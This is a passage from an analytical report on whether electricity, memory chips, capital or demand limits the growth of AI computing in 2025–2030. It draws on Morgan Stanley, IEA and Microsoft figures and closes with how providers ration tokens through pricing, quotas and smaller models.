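Yet Microsoft was still short of capacity three months later. Its savings may have made room for waiting customers or encouraged new use. The savings also applied to particular products, while other customers moved to larger models and longer tasks. The premise that efficiency will not close the gap is therefore plausible for frontier models and agents, but probably wrong for ordinary chat, which small models can increasingly handle.

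### Whether powered sites grow more slowly than chip supply

The strongest evidence for this premise comes from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Bryant quotes its analysts as saying "there are more semiconductors being built than places to put them." EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) reports that American developers could be short of 32 gigawatts, or 34% of the power they need, even after counting power from gas turbines and fuel cells.

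Morgan Stanley expects 19 gigawatts of onsite turbines and engines between 2026 and 2028, plus 6 gigawatts of fuel cells, according to 李 in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的"尾部风险*, a Chinese financial news article. The total of 25 gigawatts is near the top of the IEA's range for onsite gas in 2030, two years later. If the IEA is right, the American shortfall could be larger than Morgan Stanley estimates.

But the shortfall also depends on how many chips factories make. If a gap of 32 gigawatts is 34% of the need, developers need about 94 gigawatts over three years and would get 62. The IEA cites analysts who think memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year worldwide through 2027. If that limit lasted through 2028, the world would add at most about 75 gigawatts of servers in three years, or 85 with cooling and other overhead. Morgan Stanley expects the United States to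 have 55% of the world's computing capacity. At that share, the new American servers would need at most about 47 gigawatts, well below the 62 that developers would get.

Morgan Stanley must therefore expect far more chips than this memory limit allows, unless it also counts power for other equipment. Electricity is the tighter constraint in the United States if the bank is right about chips, but memory is tighter if the IEA's analysts are right.

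If computing capacity kept growing at Epoch AI's rate of 3.4-fold a year and computation per watt improved by 35% a year, AI's power use would grow 2.5-fold a year. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to grow by only about 25% a year to 2030. The IEA bases this figure on chip shipments, so the comparison suggests that Epoch AI's trend will slow, but not that electricity will be the reason.

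Construction delays are also weaker evidence of an electricity shortage than they appear. Bryant reports that half of the large data centres announced for 2026 have yet to break ground, but the causes include permits, local opposition, and shortages of labour and equipment. More electricity would not help a site without a permit or electricians. First-time developers account for almost half of planned American capacity. In November, Morgan Stanley estimated that about 5 gigawatts of American capacity could slip to 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026), but the bank still expected the large cloud companies mostly to keep to their spending plans.

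### Chips and memory

According to the IEA, a shortage of capacity for packaging, the last stage of making a chip, limited chip production in 2025. High-bandwidth memory then became the limit in late 2025 and early 2026. The leading AI chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory also takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

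Between late 2024 and late 2025, manufacturers' stocks of memory fell from nearly four months' supply to about three weeks' supply. A new factory takes about two years to start production, so the IEA expects the shortage to last through at least the end of 2027. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reports that in June, shortages of memory and packaging were affecting cloud prices and companies' access to AI chips.

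The tenfold rise in memory prices is good evidence that memory was the binding constraint, because companies would have little reason to pay so much for parts they could not use. If powered sites became the only limit, companies would postpone orders and memory prices should fall. Morgan Stanley expects makers of memory and optical parts to lose orders before Nvidia does if projects are late. But memory prices are an imperfect guide, because buyers may stockpile parts when they fear a shortage.

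Chip production is also vulnerable to helium shortages, because factories use helium to cool their equipment. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the Middle East conflict of 2026. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most advanced chips, had been getting more than half of their helium from the Gulf. Manufacturers kept production going by using stocks and turning to other suppliers.

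The main argument against chips as the lasting limit is that factories can expand faster than grids. A memory factory started in 2026 could be producing in 2028, while a transmission line started at the same time might not open until 2030 or later. According to 李, the chief executives of the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom have both said that power is harder to arrange than chips or memory. Both men have a reason to blame slow deployment on something other than chips, but their companies have also allowed for shortages of land, power and buildings in their own sales forecasts.

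A power shortage may show up as low chip sales rather than a large stock of unused chips, and an observer could mistake those low sales for weak demand. Bryant notes that Amazon typically buys servers only a few months before a data centre opens. If the building is late, Amazon can delay the order, and the manufacturer may sell the chips to someone else or make fewer.

### Capital

At the IEA's figure of $40–50 billion per gigawatt, using 25 gigawatts of servers a year would cost $1.0–1.25 trillion. The leading cloud companies planned to invest $715 billion in 2026, and even that would absorb nearly all the cash from their operations. They had already issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025.

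Capital isn't yet the limit for the strongest companies. Microsoft invested $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although it had forecast more than $50 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026). Hood blamed part of the difference on late deliveries of capacity from other companies, so Microsoft had money that it could not yet turn into computing. Microsoft expects positive free cash flow through June 2027. Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter, but it still planned to invest up to $145 billion this year.

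Newer companies depend much more on lenders. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, has contracts for 8.8 gigawatts of projects, mostly for OpenAI. None of its data centres is operating, and only a fraction of the capacity is under construction. Nvidia is guaranteeing $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments for the projects, according to 卜 in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*. If the projects need this guarantee, credit is probably close to limiting them.

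A delay in getting power can also make it harder to borrow. Nscale, a London company, has a $44.6 billion contract to supply Anthropic with computing, but Anthropic may be able to cancel it without penalty if Nscale delivers late. Nscale's lenders therefore have to worry about the grid connection as well as the customer. Some other contracts put the risk on the AI company. For example, Anthropic has to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033 even if it does not use the computing.

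AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets that are not yet in service, according to 卜. At 8% interest, financing them would cost about $28 billion a year. The longer buildings wait for power, the more money companies need to produce the same number of tokens, and lenders have already become more selective.

### Demand

Adoption is still low even for well-established products. Microsoft had sold 30 million paid Copilot licences by July, enough for about 7% of its more than 450 million business users, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Many customers received discounts of 20–40%.

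The supply of machines can still limit total use today even if most people use very little, because a small number of heavy users can fill the available capacity. Microsoft's Copilot licences grew from 20 million to 30 million in one quarter, and conversations per user nearly doubled over a year. If most of its business customers adopted Copilot, Microsoft would need much more capacity than it has.

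Demand could still fail later if AI does not earn enough. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, declined to deny that there is a bubble and said that AI has to produce growth across the whole economy for the boom to end well (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). Future demand also depends heavily on a few customers. Microsoft's contracted future revenue from businesses rose 84% in the year to June 2026, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. If OpenAI could not sell the computing it has promised to buy, much of that apparent demand would disappear.

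Demand can also be the binding constraint at some hours and not others. Anthropic has encouraged customers to work at quieter times, which suggests that it has spare machines then. An extra customer at those times would increase the number of tokens served, rather than only displacing someone else as they would at a busy hour. Agents that can wait reduce this problem because they can run during quiet hours.

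### Nadella's chips without power

Microsoft is the best-known case of a company without enough power for its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* reports a late 2025 podcast interview in which Satya Nadella said his problem was a shortage of power, not a surplus of computing, and warned that he could have chips in stock "that I can't plug in". Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) also quotes him as saying he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings ready for servers. He was partly complaining about how quickly data centers could be built near sources of power, so more electricity alone would not have solved his problem.

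CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reports that even then, Microsoft planned to raise its AI capacity by more than 80% within a year. By July 2026, it was adding a gigawatt in a quarter. Over the previous year, it had also nearly halved the time between receiving new AI chips and putting them to use in its largest regions.

Two-thirds of the $41 billion that Microsoft invested in that quarter went to short-lived equipment, mainly processors. The company would have had little reason to buy so many if most would sit in storage. Directions on Microsoft reports that customers pay for new capacity as soon as it opens. These facts suggest that Microsoft now has fewer chips sitting unused for lack of power, although it is still short of computing capacity overall.

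The table gives other signs that could help identify the constraint.

| Sign | What it suggests | Evidence from 2025–26 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers waiting for power | Powered sites bind | Oracle's 1.3-gigawatt Wisconsin site may not have full power until October 2028 or later | 李 |
| Low stocks of parts | Chips or memory bind | Memory stocks fell to three weeks' supply | IEA |
| High rents for computing | Supply is short for any reason | SpaceX rents out capacity at extremely high prices | Bryant |
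| Companies cut spending because they cannot borrow | Capital binds | Meta's free cash flow turned negative, but it kept investing | Herrera |
| Idle machines at busy hours | Demand binds | Microsoft's new capacity earns money immediately | Directions on Microsoft |
| Cancelled projects | Any constraint could be the cause | China cancelled many projects after officials warned of overinvestment | IEA |

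Reports of chips or servers waiting for power are easier to find than reports of powered buildings standing empty for lack of chips. This is evidence that electricity is the limit at individual sites. It is weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because a company that cannot get chips may not build at all.

### How the answer changes with place and time

In the United States, a shortage of sites with enough power probably already limits many large projects. China has plenty of new power, but American export controls have restricted its access to the most advanced chips since 2022. Weak demand could also be a constraint there, since China's president was among those who warned against building too many data centres. Another gigawatt of power would therefore be worth much more to an American operator than to a Chinese one.

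Companies can move some American computing work abroad, and Morgan Stanley has cut its estimate of the American share of world computing from 60% to 55%. But the bank thinks slow permits in Europe and political risk in the Middle East limit how much can move. Where chips remain scarce, moving a project raises the world's token output only if its chips would otherwise have waited for power or gone to a less efficient site.

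Until the end of 2027, memory will probably limit the number of AI servers worldwide, while power delays determine where companies can use them. Between 2028 and 2030, new memory factories should ease the chip shortage faster than new power lines and turbines can ease the power shortage, so electricity will most likely be the main limit, especially in the United States. 李 cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that the country will need more than 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030. The existing workforce could install only about 10–20 gigawatts of gas plants a year.

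The IEA expects physical limits to loosen after 2030 as manufacturers and utilities expand. Growth would then depend more on whether companies can earn enough from AI to justify the investment. Financing could become the binding constraint first if lenders lost confidence before 2028, because developers would cancel projects and leave some turbines and chips without buyers.

### How providers ration tokens

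Whichever input is scarce, providers have to decide whose requests to serve, and one way is to charge more. 龙, in *摩根士丹利：电力短缺正成为AI的核心瓶颈*, reports Morgan Stanley's view that a shortage gives owners of computing more control over prices. The bank thinks businesses are not very sensitive to price, so higher prices would mainly shift computing towards the most valuable uses. Prices for a given capability have been falling so fast that scarcity may only slow the fall.

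Microsoft has started charging for some AI by use as well as by subscription. Under a flat subscription, a user pays nothing for an extra task, however much computing it takes. When each task costs money, the user has a reason to skip the least valuable ones. Charging by use has not stopped growth, however. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers paying by use grew by more than 75% in the third quarter of 2026, and that credits spent on agents at GitHub, Microsoft's service for developers, more than doubled.

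Providers can also ration computing without changing the price, through quotas such as Anthropic's peak-hour limits and OpenAI's limit of one Dot per user, or by giving some products priority. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft executives told Business Insider that Copilot gets computing before Azure cloud customers do.

A third response is to use smaller models. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and everyday users to move to cheaper ones that will soon match today's best. Microsoft says one of its small coding models already does the most common tasks in Excel about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, at a much lower cost. People with ordinary requests might hardly notice, but those with the hardest problems would have to pay more or wait.

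AI companies can also shift computing from training to inference. If training uses 35% of AI's electricity, shifting half of that would raise inference capacity by about 27% with no new power. This would slow progress on the next models, which companies may be unwilling to accept while they compete to have the best one.

Limiting chat would save much less energy than limiting agents. At Bahi's reference values, one task delegated to a coding agent uses about as much energy as 440 short chat answers. A provider short of power can therefore keep basic chat free for most people and ration agents.
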